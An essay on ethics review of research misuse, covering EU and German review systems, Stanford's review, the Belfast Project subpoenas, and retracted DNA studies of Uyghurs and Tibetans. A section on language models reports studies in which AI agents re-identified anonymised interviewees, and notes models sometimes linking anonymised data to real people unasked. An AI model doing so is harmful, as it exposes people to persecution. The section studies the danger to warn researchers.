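Applicants for funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, must state whether others could misuse their work. The European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021), the third version since 2015 and apparently still the latest, lists five kinds of research that are especially open to misuse. Three concern crime and terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful materials or methods. The fourth is surveillance technology that could curtail human rights. The fifth covers research on minorities or vulnerable groups, and social, behavioural or genetic profiling that others could use to stigmatise, harass or intimidate people.

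Applicants then work through a set of screening questions, including these:

- Could the methods or knowledge directly harm the security of individuals, groups or states?
- What would happen if they "ended up in the wrong hands"?
- Could they serve purposes other than the intended ones, and would that be unethical?
- Does the work involve minorities, vulnerable groups or profiling?

The Commission also wants applicants to consider risks that will outlast the project.

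The sociologist would have to answer yes to the question about vulnerable groups and explain the danger and her precautions in a written self-assessment. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) sets out the next steps. The Commission, helped by independent ethics experts, screens the proposal and can clear it, clear it on conditions, such as the appointment of an outside ethics adviser, or send it for a fuller assessment. That assessment is for serious or complex issues, and the guide's examples include potential misuse and vulnerable populations, so the migrant survey could well be sent for one. The assessors can ask for more information and write requirements into the grant agreement. If they still refuse clearance after a second assessment, the EU cannot fund the project.

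For research that could affect human rights, the Commission suggests a human rights impact assessment, advice from human rights experts, caution in publishing, or a change in the research design, such as replacing real records with invented ones (dummy data). Elsewhere in the note, it mentions publishing only part of the results.

Not all of these remedies would help with the migrant survey. Dummy data let engineers test software without exposing anyone, but they cannot show where real migrants go. Partial publication would work better. The sociologist could report how many people use clinics, churches and charities in each district, and leave out the names and the map. If a district had only one free clinic, she would have to merge that district's figures with those of its neighbours.

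The Commission can check projects while they are under way and can reduce or end the grant of a researcher who breaks the agreed conditions. Researchers must also report substantial new ethics issues. If the sociologist discovered that half her respondents ate at the same church kitchen, she would have to tell the Commission and address the danger.

It is less clear whether reviewers would count use by the police as misuse. Applicants declare possible use by criminals and terrorists as a security issue, and other misuse as an ethics issue. The Commission does not discuss a government that uses findings lawfully against people on its own territory. One reviewer might argue that arrests under immigration law are not misuse at all. Another could reply that the Commission tells applicants to consider any harm to human rights and civil liberties. The Commission's department for migration and home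 affairs issued the note jointly with its research department. That is a good reason for the sociologist to find a human rights expert outside government, though it does not show that reviewers would side with the police.

Rauhala and Kalokairinou (2021) write in *Ethics in Social Science and Humanities* that researchers' responsibility to society includes avoiding potential misuse of their results. They refer anyone who studies refugees to a separate note on research with refugees, asylum seekers and migrants. The European Commission requested this guidance for social scientists but does not treat it as official.

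The EU procedure needs independent experts because applicants miss many ethics issues. Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, examined 8,482 proposals selected for EU funding between 2016 and 2019, under the previous research programme. Reviewers cleared 58 per cent of them only conditionally. In that group, applicants from the social sciences and humanities had identified 2,916 ethics issues and the experts found 6,055.

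The comparison makes applicants look worse than they were, because it leaves out every proposal that reviewers cleared outright, including those in which applicants had dealt with all the issues themselves. It also gives little information about misuse, because most of the issues fell into six other categories, such as human participants, personal data and animals. Reviewers could reject a project on ethical grounds, but Buljan and colleagues describe this as very rare.

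### Germany's advisory committees

In 2014 the DFG, the funder that had once supported Ritter, and the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, called on researchers to think about misuse and on their institutions to help them do so. Universities and institutes responded by setting up committees for ethics in security-relevant research (KEF in German). Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, count at least 122 such bodies, which advise more than 300 institutions.

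Research is security-relevant if others could misuse its results to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. It is "of concern" if they could do so directly and the damage could be significant. The definition applies to every discipline. It includes harm to freedom and dignity, so it covers a map that could lead to arrests.

Under the model rules for the committees, researchers should ask for advice before starting a project with significant risks of misuse. The procedure therefore depends on researchers noticing the danger themselves. A joint body of the DFG and the Leopoldina has drawn up questions to help them and the committees, but it deliberately sets no fixed limits on what people may study.

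The committee should ask whether the risks are new or could also arise from work already in print, which is close to asking about added capability. If the charities advertise their addresses, the police learn little from a list of them. But the number of undocumented visitors at each address is new information, and the police could use it to choose among them. The committee should also consider the harm of not doing the research, since the city might then open its next clinic in the wrong district. Finally, it should ask whether conditions on the project or changes to the publication would reduce the risk enough.

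The committee can then approve the survey, approve it with conditions, or advise against part or all of it, but the decision remains with the researcher. If the committee told the sociologist to leave out the map and she published it anyway, she would not be breaking any of the committee's rules, though her university or funder might object.

The committees discussed at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023 and advised outright against nine. The real number of cases is probably higher, because only 72 of 142 contact persons answered the latest survey. That survey covered 2022 and 2023, when committees advised on at least 30 projects. Seven came from biology, six from engineering and two from computer science, and respondents named no field for the other 15. Committees approved at least seven projects without conditions and eleven with conditions, and advised against two entirely. One was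 an energy project that the committee considered an arms collaboration, and the other involved Chinese partners known to work with the Chinese military. Neither committee objected on the grounds that a government might use the findings against a minority.

Some committees told biologists working with dangerous pathogens to bring risky results back for another review before publishing them. The same condition would suit the migrant survey, because the sociologist cannot know before the interviews whether her respondents are spread across forty places or concentrated in two.

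The count by field for 2016 to 2023 includes cases from psychology, the humanities and political science, but the respondents kept many details confidential. To show what such a case might look like, Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert describe a 2021 study by T. Frissen of young people who look for extremist Islamist material online. Videos of beheadings were the most popular material but had little potential to radicalise. Few people sought out the online magazines of Islamic State and al-Qaeda, which had the greatest effect on readers' thinking. Such findings could help both recruiters and people who run prevention programmes.

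Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert mention only terrorist and extremist groups as possible misusers of Frissen's research. But Frissen also examined which characteristics make people susceptible, and police could use a list of those characteristics to put young Muslims who had done nothing wrong under surveillance. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert do consider misuse by governments when they discuss the attempt to infer sexual orientation from photographs, pointing to countries that criminalize homosexuality.

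Many researchers may not know they can ask for advice. Contact persons rated their own committee's visibility below 50 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, and a quarter rated it below 30. At more than a third of the institutions, an existing ethics committee has taken on security-relevant research as an extra task. The application forms of traditional ethics committees still concentrate on participants' welfare. A sociologist filling one in might describe her consent procedure at length without mentioning that the police could use her findings.

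### Stanford's condition on grants

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review began with an email about a rejected grant application. In the email, the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that American boards look at risks to human subjects rather than to human society, according to Stanford University's *Q&A* with the founders. The founders could not change the federal rule, so they attached a separate review to research funding. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when it covered grants from the university's institute for artificial intelligence.

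Applicants write a short statement about the dangers their work could pose to society, to groups within it and to other countries. For each danger, they name a principle that researchers in their field should follow and say how they will apply it in their project. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal the institute wants to fund. They can approve it or ask for changes, and the exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page. The institute releases the money once the process is complete. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, the institute's leaders decide, according to Stanford's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* form.

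The sociologist would face this review only if she applied to a funding programme that used it. She might write that the police could use her results to find migrants, that nobody should publish the places that people at risk of arrest depend on, and that she would therefore report only totals for each type of service. The panel could put her in touch with an immigration lawyer or a migrants' organisation. If she insisted on the map, the funder could refuse the grant, but she could still do the survey with other funding.

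In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for further discussion of all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several. Dual use was a common concern in the reviews of small projects. Researchers raised it in ten of their statements, and panel members raised it in eight of their responses.

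Two of these projects show how the panel dealt with possible use by repressive governments. One team wanted to build models that interpret remote-sensing data for sustainability work. The researchers acknowledged that authoritarian states might use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that such states could already collect the data to train their own. Panel members replied that this assumed those states would find other data more attractive, and that naming a danger does not prevent it. They still approved the project without requiring an answer. That was reasonable if the researchers were right about what the states could already do, but nobody seems to have checked.

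The other team was developing a way to sense stress in people at work, which a repressive government or an employer could use to monitor them. The panel asked for specific safeguards. The team at first described only how it would protect its own data, but eventually promised to explain the privacy features of its design, and why they matter, in every paper. This might persuade other engineers to copy the features, but a government that wanted to monitor people could leave them out.

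Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers behind the 35 small projects, and researchers from 23 of them replied. Of the respondents, 58 per cent said that the review had influenced their design, though the sample was small and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 37 to 77 per cent. All were willing to go through the review again, but 37 per cent of those whom the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if they had to.

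The interviews suggest a smaller effect so far. Of 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change they had made, and six others expected the review to shape projects that had barely started. One engineer was thinking of making privacy the main research question. These are self-reports, and Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know how much the interviewees had thought about ethics beforehand. A few had applied for the grant because of the review, so they may have been more receptive than most.

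The review has since grown to more than 70 proposals, but Stanford still cites the first-year results as its evidence. In 2025 Waeiss and colleagues, who include two of the founders, acknowledged that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals would take a great deal of academics' time. They feared that a larger scheme might become a checklist.

### Whether review has prevented misuse

Nobody has shown that any of these systems prevented misuse. The EU study counted the issues that experts raised, the German survey counted votes, and Stanford asked researchers what they thought of the process. None of them tracked who used the findings after publication. The German questionnaire also had no question about whether researchers had taken the committee's advice, so it is unknown how many of the nine projects with negative opinions went ahead.

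Refusals are rare in all three systems. This may be because most research is harmless, because the conditions reviewers set remove most of the danger, or because reviewers are too lenient with colleagues. In Germany, the researchers with the most dangerous plans may also never have asked for advice. The EU and Stanford largely avoid that problem because they review every project they intend to fund through these programmes.

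Reviewers can also miss an immediate danger. In *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), a set of interviews with researchers in the EU, one participant described a study that might have made people's computers visit forbidden websites in countries where doing so could carry the death penalty. The ethics board had approved it. This is one person's recollection, and the danger came from the study itself rather than from its findings. But a board that misses an immediate danger is unlikely to foresee how the police might use an article two years later.

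A proper test would compare similar projects with and without review and follow both for years. This would be very hard, because security services seldom reveal which articles they have read, and a finding may go unused until the government changes. Researchers could more easily compare project plans with the resulting articles to see whether review led authors to remove place names or merge small groups.

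Evidence of this kind is also scarce for other forms of ethics review. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that earlier studies of ethics review at computing conferences did not examine whether review changed the research. Waeiss and colleagues write that there is still no strong evidence that ordinary American ethics boards protect participants.

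## Interviews that governments can demand or de-anonymize

A researcher who leaves dangerous details out of an article usually still has them in recordings, transcripts and field notes, which a government can go to court to get. If the researcher has published the transcripts without names, officials can also try to identify the speakers, and language models have made this much easier.

### The Belfast Project

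In 2001, Boston College in Massachusetts began interviewing people who had fought in the Troubles, the conflict in Northern Ireland that started in the late 1960s. The journalist Ed Moloney proposed and directed the work, known as the Belfast Project. When the interviews ended in 2006, the archive covered 41 people: 26 from the republican side, 14 from Protestant paramilitary groups and one from law enforcement. Anthony McIntyre, a former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), interviewed the republicans.

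Interviewees risked prosecution for what they described, and former comrades might treat them as informers. The college therefore identified each one by a code, and only Moloney and the librarian in charge, Robert O'Neill, were to have the key to the names. It stored the recordings in a restricted room in Massachusetts after deciding that Belfast was not safe. Interviewees signed an agreement that nobody would get access to their recordings during their lifetime without their approval.

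The college could not keep this promise. Before the project began, O'Neill warned Moloney that he could not guarantee the college could refuse a court order. Moloney's contract said that interviewees should get guarantees only "to the extent American law allows", but the agreements the interviewees signed omitted that limit. Chief Judge Lynch (2012), in *In re Request from the United Kingdom*, called the resulting dispute "clearly avoidable".

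In 2010 Moloney published *Voices from the Grave*, based on the interviews with Brendan Hughes of the IRA and David Ervine of the Ulster Volunteer Force, a loyalist group. Both men had died, so the book did not break the promise to them, but the police learned from it that the archive existed. Newspapers in Northern Ireland also reported that Dolours Price, a former IRA member who was still alive, had spoken to academics at a university in the Boston area. She had reportedly admitted a part in the killing of four people, including Jean McConville, a mother of ten whom the IRA abducted in 1972.

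British authorities investigating McConville's murder asked the United States for help under a treaty. In May 2011 the college received subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, for the Hughes and Price interviews. In August it received more subpoenas, for anything in the archive about McConville's abduction and death. The college handed over the Hughes material and fought the other demands. It lost the dispute over the Price interviews and did not appeal that decision. Moloney and McIntyre brought their own case and also lost. Lynch held that a promise of confidentiality gives researchers no constitutional right to withhold evidence from a criminal investigation, and wrote that such an investigation "is not subject to veto by academic researchers".

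The college had more success in limiting how many interviews it had to hand over. A district judge had read more than 170 interviews with 24 people and ordered the release of 85. On appeal, a second ruling, *In re Request from the United Kingdom* (Torruella, 2013), cut the number to 11 because the others contained nothing relevant to McConville's death. One interviewee, coded as "Z", had given 42 interviews, of which only two were relevant.

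The courts did not ask how much the interviews would add to what the government could already do. The district judge thought it "virtually inconceivable" that the British did not already know what two of the interviews revealed about a secret unit within the IRA. Torruella ordered the college to hand over both anyway, because evidence can be relevant even if the police already have it.

The man prosecuted over McConville's death was Ivor Bell, a veteran republican whom police arrested in 2014. Detectives claimed he was Z, according to News Sniffer's *Former IRA chief cleared over Jean McConville killing*, an archived news report. He faced two charges of soliciting her murder, as the judge set out in O'Hara (2019), *R v Ivor Bell*. By then Bell was 82 and had dementia, so the court held a trial of the facts, a hearing to decide whether a defendant unfit for trial did what prosecutors allege.

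The Irish News (2019) reported that O'Hara found "overwhelming" evidence that the voice on the recordings was Bell's, but excluded them as unreliable because of the interviewer's bias. He also criticised the project for giving participants a "false guarantee" of confidentiality, according to The Irish Times' *Ivor Bell ruling may jeopardise future Troubles prosecutions*. Prosecutors then offered no further evidence and the jury acquitted Bell, according to the Public Prosecution Service's *PPS statement regarding the acquittal of Ivor Bell*.

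This was a murder inquiry by a democratic state, not persecution, and McConville's family had a strong claim to the evidence. But a government that wanted to find members of a banned movement could use the same kind of treaty. The US Attorney General can refuse or narrow a British request, but Lynch held that private people cannot challenge that decision in court. Interviewees would therefore depend largely on American officials to recognise a foreign government's bad motives. Police in the persecuting country would not need a treaty to obtain recordings kept there.

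Boston College closed the project in 2014 and offered to return recordings to surviving participants. An accurate warning at the start would have been fairer to participants, but it might have ended the project. O'Neill doubted that any paramilitary would have taken part without the assurances.

### The push to publish data

While Boston College was fighting to keep its interviews private, political scientists were asking one another to publish more of their evidence. Data Access and Research Transparency (DA-RT) began in 2010 as a committee of the American Political Science Association, according to FORRT's *Data Access and Research Transparency (DA-RT)*. It led to a joint statement that editors of 27 journals signed. *Data Access and Research Transparency (DA-RT)* (2015), the version in *Political Science Research and Methods*, committed the editors to requiring authors, by 15 January 2016,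 to deposit the data they cited in a trusted digital repository. *Political Analysis*' *Editors' Note* describes that journal's part in drafting the statement, which *State Politics & Policy Quarterly* also published.

One argument for open data is that it makes fraud harder. In 2015 the discovery of falsified data in a well-known study of attitudes to gay marriage embarrassed the discipline. The statement allowed rules to differ between journals. Arthur Lupia, a political scientist who helped create the standards, told Inside Higher Ed that editors had committed to clarifying their guidelines or developing new ones.

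Sharing the data from a study of an opposition movement may mean publishing a transcript in which an organiser explains how members meet. In one of the reports of the Qualitative Transparency Deliberations, Shesterinina, Pollack and Arriola (2018) argued that protecting participants must come before transparency, especially under authoritarian or repressive governments. Removing names may not help much in such places. A security service that has followed a foreign researcher for a month may have a list of 30 people she met, and it only has to match each transcript to someone on the list.

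The Deliberations were political scientists' main response to the dispute. Over three years, hundreds of scholars took part and 13 working groups wrote reports. *The Qualitative Transparency Deliberations*, which summarises them, describes qualitative researchers' serious concerns about general transparency requirements. The reports recommended that editors, reviewers and funders judge openness by standards suited to each kind of research. For example, an author might explain how she chose and questioned her interviewees without publishing what each one said.

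Scholars who work in authoritarian states have similarly proposed being open about methods instead of sources, and sharing anonymised interviews with selected colleagues. Sharing the interviews matters if editors want to detect invented evidence, because a description of methods cannot prove that an interview took place. But a court can also demand the transcripts from any colleague who receives them.

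### Where each protection fails

Laud Humphreys's *Tearoom Trade* (1970) was an early warning about records that look anonymous. Humphreys, an American sociologist, watched men have sex in public toilets in the 1960s, when it was a crime, and wrote down their cars' licence numbers. He used official vehicle records to find their names and addresses, and later interviewed some of them at home on the pretext of a health survey. Critics mostly attacked the deception. But until he destroyed his records, the police could have used them to find and arrest the men, since anyone with access to the vehicle register could match a licence number to a name.

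Destroying the key that links codes to names removes the easiest way to identify participants. It would not have been enough in Belfast, because a voice or a life story told over 42 interviews can also identify a speaker. Researchers would have to destroy the recordings too, and cut identifying details from the transcripts. They could then not return an interview to someone who wanted to withdraw it, or prove to a sceptical editor that the person existed. They would also have to do this before a subpoena arrives, since destroying evidence afterwards can be a crime.

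In the United States, a certificate of confidentiality gives much firmer legal protection than a researcher's promise of confidentiality. NIH issues certificates automatically for research it funds that collects sensitive, identifiable information. Other researchers can apply if their subject is related to health, so a study of drug users can qualify but an oral history of a guerrilla war probably cannot. The holder generally must not disclose such information in American legal proceedings without the participant's consent. A certificate has no force in a foreign court and does not stop police abroad from seizing a researcher's laptop.

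Controlled access keeps casual readers out of an archive, but courts can still demand the material. Boston College's archive was far more restricted than most, but it was still subpoenaed. An archive outside the persecuting country is still safer than one inside it, especially if the host government is unlikely to cooperate with the persecuting government.

A researcher can also publish summaries instead of transcripts. Summaries leave out the speaker's phrasing and many incidental details, but they make the work harder to check. A court can still demand any transcript that survives. A summary can also identify someone if it keeps an unusual combination of facts, such as that the speaker is a doctor who left the army and opened a clinic in a particular valley.

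The DA-RT statement lets editors exempt restricted data, including data that must be kept confidential. An exemption protects interviews from compulsory publication but not from a court order. It also depends on an editor who may know little about the country and may decline to consider the article. To avoid rejection, a scholar might share more than she thinks is safe.

### Language models and published interviews

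In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its software had conducted about how people used AI at work. The participants had consented, and the company had removed some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned published work. Language models that could search the web linked six of the 24 to specific publications. Some of these publications were theses, which have a single author and so identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

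Li told Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the interviews down. The company replied that participants had agreed to publication of the raw transcripts and had been warned not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But Li found that the interviewer had told participants in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed to you", which many people would understand as a promise of anonymity.

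In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the people behind 33 of the scientists' interviews. Their system gave 11 names, of which they judged nine correct and two wrong, though they could not be certain. They also tested it on 338 people who had linked their accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to their real identities. Given a summary of each person's posts, with the links and other direct identifiers removed, the system named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people trying to hide.

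The largest test came in October. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched for all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviewees and found 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. They counted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four attempts. But a model can repeat a mistake, and nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the names were right.

Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so that they could check the models' answers. The best models identified the person in 47 to 48 per cent of them. This rate is much higher than 3.4 per cent partly because everyone in the test had a public profile and had discussed their work online. Professors were the easiest to identify and actors were among the hardest.

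Six of the model set-ups were right 89 to 97 per cent of the time when they expressed high confidence. Police could use these confidence ratings to decide which names to pursue first. But when the search results included the right person and a model failed to pick them, it usually named someone else rather than no one. Police who acted on that name could arrest someone who never gave an interview.

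Standard anonymisation did little to stop models from identifying speakers. Wen and Li took 143 interviews whose speakers had been identified by at least one model, and used common software to mask the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85 per cent of them, because a job, a project and a date can be enough together. Replacing true details with plausible false ones protected the speaker from every model in only 44 of the 143 interviews, and it would make the interviews useless for many kinds of research.

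Telling the models to protect privacy reduced their average success rate from 75 to 22 per cent, but police would not give that instruction. AI companies also cannot prevent misuse just by making their own services refuse, because anyone can download two of the best-performing models.

None of these tests covered the people most at risk, such as villagers with no online presence or activists who conceal their work, and models may do much worse with them. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. But the tests relied on the public web and what the models had already learned. A security service could add phone and border-crossing records and its own list of suspects, and a short list makes matching much easier.

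The tests were dual-use research. The ethics board at ETH Zurich approved Lermen and colleagues' work, and the board at Northeastern University approved Wen and Li's study as exempt. Both teams argued that publication would help attackers little because the tools were already widely available, and that researchers and the public needed the warning. To make the attacks harder to copy, Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and data, and Wen and Li withheld the artificial interviews and the answers. This seems a reasonable compromise, since other researchers can learn how serious the danger is without having a ready-made tool.

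### Text that is already public

Many researchers released transcripts when identifying a speaker took hours of skilled work, and they could reasonably assume that nobody would spend that long on an ordinary interviewee. That assumption no longer holds for people with distinctive careers and a public record, and it is getting weaker for others. Li points out that an interview about unpublished research may become identifiable once the research is published. Models are also improving. On the 143 selected interviews, a small model from April 2025 identified 42 per cent of the speakers, and a stronger one from July 2026 identified 95 per cent.

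Archives should restrict access to old interview transcripts that could lead to arrest, even though this cannot recall copies already downloaded. They should start with transcripts from countries where the government has become more repressive since the fieldwork. Researchers can also tell participants about the new risk and ask whether they still want the text to be public, but only where contact is safe, because a message from a foreign university may attract a repressive government's attention.

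For new releases, Lermen and colleagues suggest first testing whether a language model can identify anyone. Running this test on a commercial service is risky because it gives the company a copy of the transcript. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes linked anonymised data to real people during harmless tasks, even when not asked to. A scholar who asks for a summary of an interview could get the speaker's name back and leave a record of it on a company's server.

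In *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text*, Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026) avoid the first problem by using models that run on the researcher's own computer to find and disguise sensitive details. They report that people who do this by hand often miss important identifiers. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a method that keeps the parts of an interview about its main topic, generalizes other details and looks for phrases someone could search online.

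Such methods work best when the identifying facts are incidental to the research. A study of how doctors use software can omit the valley where one of them works. But in a study of how a banned union organises, the factory, the strike and the speaker's role may both identify the speaker and be the evidence. Ethnographers have long known that false names do not hide a speaker from the neighbours. Figures in a table can be rounded or suppressed, but there is no close equivalent for a life story. In these cases the safest choice is usually to publish the analysis and either keep the transcript private or destroy it once the work is finished.

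## Retracted DNA studies of Uyghurs and Tibetans

A DNA profile reveals something about the donor's relatives as well as the donor, and a large collection of profiles reveals something about a whole people, whereas an interview transcript mainly endangers the person who spoke. Since 2019, journals have retracted more than 30 papers that used DNA or other biometric data from people in China, many of them Uyghurs or Tibetans. Most of the editors said the authors could not show that participants had consented or that an ethics board had approved the study.

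Complaints from Yves Moreau, a bioinformatician at the University of Leuven in Belgium, led to most of these retractions. He thinks the papers support a police system that controls minorities, and that signed consent forms would not change this.

### What the papers measured

Most of the papers are in forensic population genetics, the study of how often particular DNA markers occur in a group. The usual markers are short tandem repeats (STRs), places where a short piece of DNA is repeated and the number of repeats varies from person to person. A laboratory counts the repeats at a set of these places, often 15 to 30 of them, and the list of counts is the person's profile.

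Courts need to know how common a DNA profile is to judge a match. A match between a suspect's profile and blood from a crime scene is strong evidence if only one man in 10,000 has that profile, but weak if one man in 50 does. The frequency can differ greatly between groups. A profile that is rare among the Han, China's majority, may be common in a Uyghur town where many men descend from one ancestor. An expert who used Han frequencies there would overstate the case against an innocent man.

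Many of the papers dealt with the Y chromosome, which fathers pass to their sons almost unchanged. Brothers, uncles and cousins on the father's side therefore often share a profile. According to The Intercept's *Journal Retracts Paper Based on DNA of Vulnerable Chinese Minorities*, police can sample a fraction of the men in an area and work out family trees for many of the rest.

Other studies looked for DNA markers that differ between groups, so that police could estimate an unknown person's ancestry. In a 2018 paper described by Just Security, a team that included police and military scientists tested 27 such markers on 10,350 people, 957 of them Uyghurs. A few studies tried to predict what someone looks like from their DNA. Erasmus Magazine's *Controversial studies by EMC researcher using Uighur DNA retracted* describes two from 2019 and gives reconstructing a face from DNA as an example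 of what the technique might do.

### What the police gain

If police find blood at the site of a banned prayer meeting, they need a database of named people to learn who was there. A population study does not identify anyone by name, but its figures help police judge how much weight to give a match, and ancestry markers suggest which group the person came from. An ancestry estimate is most useful when police have no named profile to compare, for example in a city far from Xinjiang where they have sampled few residents. If the estimate suggested Uyghur ancestry, they could question the few Uyghurs who live there.

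In Xinjiang and Tibet, the published figures add much less because the authorities have already taken DNA from nearly everyone. Moreau accepts this, and called the published information "itself not very dangerous" in Radio Free Asia's *Researcher concerned about ‘unethical’ Chinese police and Uyghur DNA research*. He was more worried about what the police gain from writing papers with academics. Police geneticists often have little training, he said, and careless profiling makes a database unreliable. A joint publication lets the police present their database as sound and gives them social status.

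If the academics correct mistakes in the laboratory, the police gain a capability they lacked, but a paper that only makes the database look respectable works more like the scientific justifications that Nazi officials cited.

### Police as collectors and authors

Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people whose homeland is Xinjiang, in north-western China. The authorities there have put an estimated one million Uyghurs and members of other minorities in camps or forced labour, according to The Intercept's *Mass Resignations at Scientific Journal Over Ethically Fraught China Genetics Papers* (2021). Moreau learned in 2016 that officials were building a DNA database through passport registration in Xinjiang, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Signs of forced consent*. Human rights groups say the authorities also took samples during supposed health checks. The police have since collected DNA from men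 across China who are not suspected of any crime.

Moreau told Retraction Watch that about half of all papers in Chinese forensic population genetics had at least one author from the police, the judiciary or a related institution. He also calculated that, relative to population size, scientists had studied Tibetans 40 times as intensively as Han, and Uyghurs 30 times as intensively.

The ratios are weaker evidence than they appear, because a study needs roughly as many samples from a small group as from a large one, so any small group will appear over-studied per head. Moreau also found that more than 20 per cent of the papers published between 2011 and 2018 focused on Uyghurs, one of 56 officially recognised ethnic groups, and this figure avoids most of the problem. Some of that interest may be scientific, since Uyghurs have an unusual mixture of eastern and western ancestry, but interest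 in their ancestry does not explain why police officers were so often among the authors.

### The first retractions

In 2015, Kuwait announced a law to collect DNA from every citizen, resident and visitor. Moreau helped lead an international campaign against it, and Kuwait dropped the law the following year. He then searched the scientific literature for work on Chinese minorities.

In 2019, *The New York Times* reported concerns that scientists had studied DNA taken under duress from hundreds of Uyghurs. Two of the studies listed Li Caixia, the chief forensic scientist at China's Ministry of Public Security, as an author, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Retraction of XPCC Study by Prominent Medical Journal*. In December 2019, Moreau called in *Nature* for action against companies that sold DNA-profiling technology to human rights abusers, as Biometric Update's *Genetics specialist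 calls for crack down on DNA databases and biometric companies* reported.

In 2020 the *International Journal of Legal Medicine* retracted a paper on the Y chromosomes of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and Hui, a Muslim minority found across much of China. Three of its authors worked for a police bureau in Xinjiang that the United States had sanctioned for its part in the repression. The journal's owner, Springer Nature, added notes to 28 other papers in three journals saying it was investigating them. By then Moreau had a file of about 80 papers, and he thought that around 1,000 needed a new ethical assessment. Human Rights Watch (2021) called on editors to reassess hundreds of papers, including those by police forces that helped persecute the people studied.

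Springer Nature journals retracted the two studies Li co-authored in August and September 2021. In December, *Human Genetics* retracted a much larger paper, which used samples from nearly 38,000 men across China, including Uyghurs and Tibetans. At least nine of its 30 authors came from police departments or police academies. Moreau had complained about it 18 months earlier, and more than two dozen other papers had used its findings.

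### The 18 papers in one journal

The largest group of retractions came from *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, a journal mainly for disease research published by the American company Wiley. In March 2021 Moreau wrote to its editor-in-chief, Suzanne Hart, about 13 papers, and later raised the number to 18. He pointed out that the journal had published only two forensic studies from outside China since its founding in 2013. He suspected that authors had singled it out to publish work on Tibetans and Muslims.

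Hart promised a quick answer but did not send one. In June Moreau wrote to the whole editorial board. Several members had not known the papers existed. Board positions were honorary, and Moreau told Radio Free Asia that only three scientists organised the review of about 500 articles a year. When the board still heard nothing, eight of its 25 members resigned.

In *Ethics in editorship*, Veltman (2025), a geneticist, describes staying on the board to press for an investigation. Wiley told the board that it had begun one as soon as it heard from Moreau, but kept members "largely in the dark" for almost three years. In February 2024 the publisher retracted all 18 papers. Veltman then resigned too, still not knowing who had handled the peer review or why so many authors had chosen the journal.

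### Delays, refusals and a journal that moved

*PLOS ONE* retracted a 2022 paper on the blood of hundreds of Tibetans three months after Moreau complained. But in early 2024, at least 70 of the more than 100 papers that he and his colleagues had reported were still under investigation after more than two years. Publishers said the cases were complex, while Moreau called the delays "editorial misconduct".

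The publisher MDPI rejected his complaints about seven papers in its journal *Genes*, saying it had found no ethical flaws. One of the papers, on the origins of the Hui, had several authors who worked for an academy under China's Ministry of Justice. But MDPI introduced extra checks in 2021 for studies of vulnerable groups.

The same ministry's Academy of Forensic Science owns *Forensic Sciences Research*, which Oxford University Press had published since 2023. Cherwell's *Oxford University Press ceases publication of Chinese-owned journal following ethical concerns* (2025) reports that the press retracted two papers whose authors included several people from the Chinese police. In 2025 the journal announced that the press would stop publishing it at the end of the year and that it would move to KeAi, a partner of Elsevier in China, according to The Independent's *Oxford University Press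 halts publication of China-sponsored journal after years of outrage* (2025). The announcement attributed the move to a wish to grow and to "pragmatic necessity", so it is unclear how much ethical concerns contributed. The academy kept its journal, and its authors can still publish there.

Retractions and new research both continued in late 2025. *Systematic evaluations of forensic effectiveness and genetic structures of two ethnic groups* (2025) used blood from 145 Kazakhs and 100 Kyrgyz in north-western China to test markers for identifying people. The paper states that every participant signed a consent form and that two university ethics committees approved the work. Nothing suggests this is untrue, but some of the retracted papers contained similar assurances, and such statements do not show whether participants felt able to refuse.

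### What the retraction notices say

In the 2020 case, the corresponding author admitted that the study went ahead without approval from the authors' ethics committee, although the paper said otherwise. An editor can retract a paper for that reason without considering the situation in Xinjiang.

Few of the later notices were based on such a clear admission. The editors who retracted the papers by Li and colleagues in 2021 wrote that the documents they had received contained "insufficient information related to the scope of the study" for them to remain confident in it. According to the notice for the study of 38,000 men, quoted by Lhamo in *Non-consensual DNA samples of Tibetans, Uyghurs used in Chinese research papers*, the journal could not "fully verify" that participants had given proper consent. The editors did not state in either case that anyone had been forced to take part.

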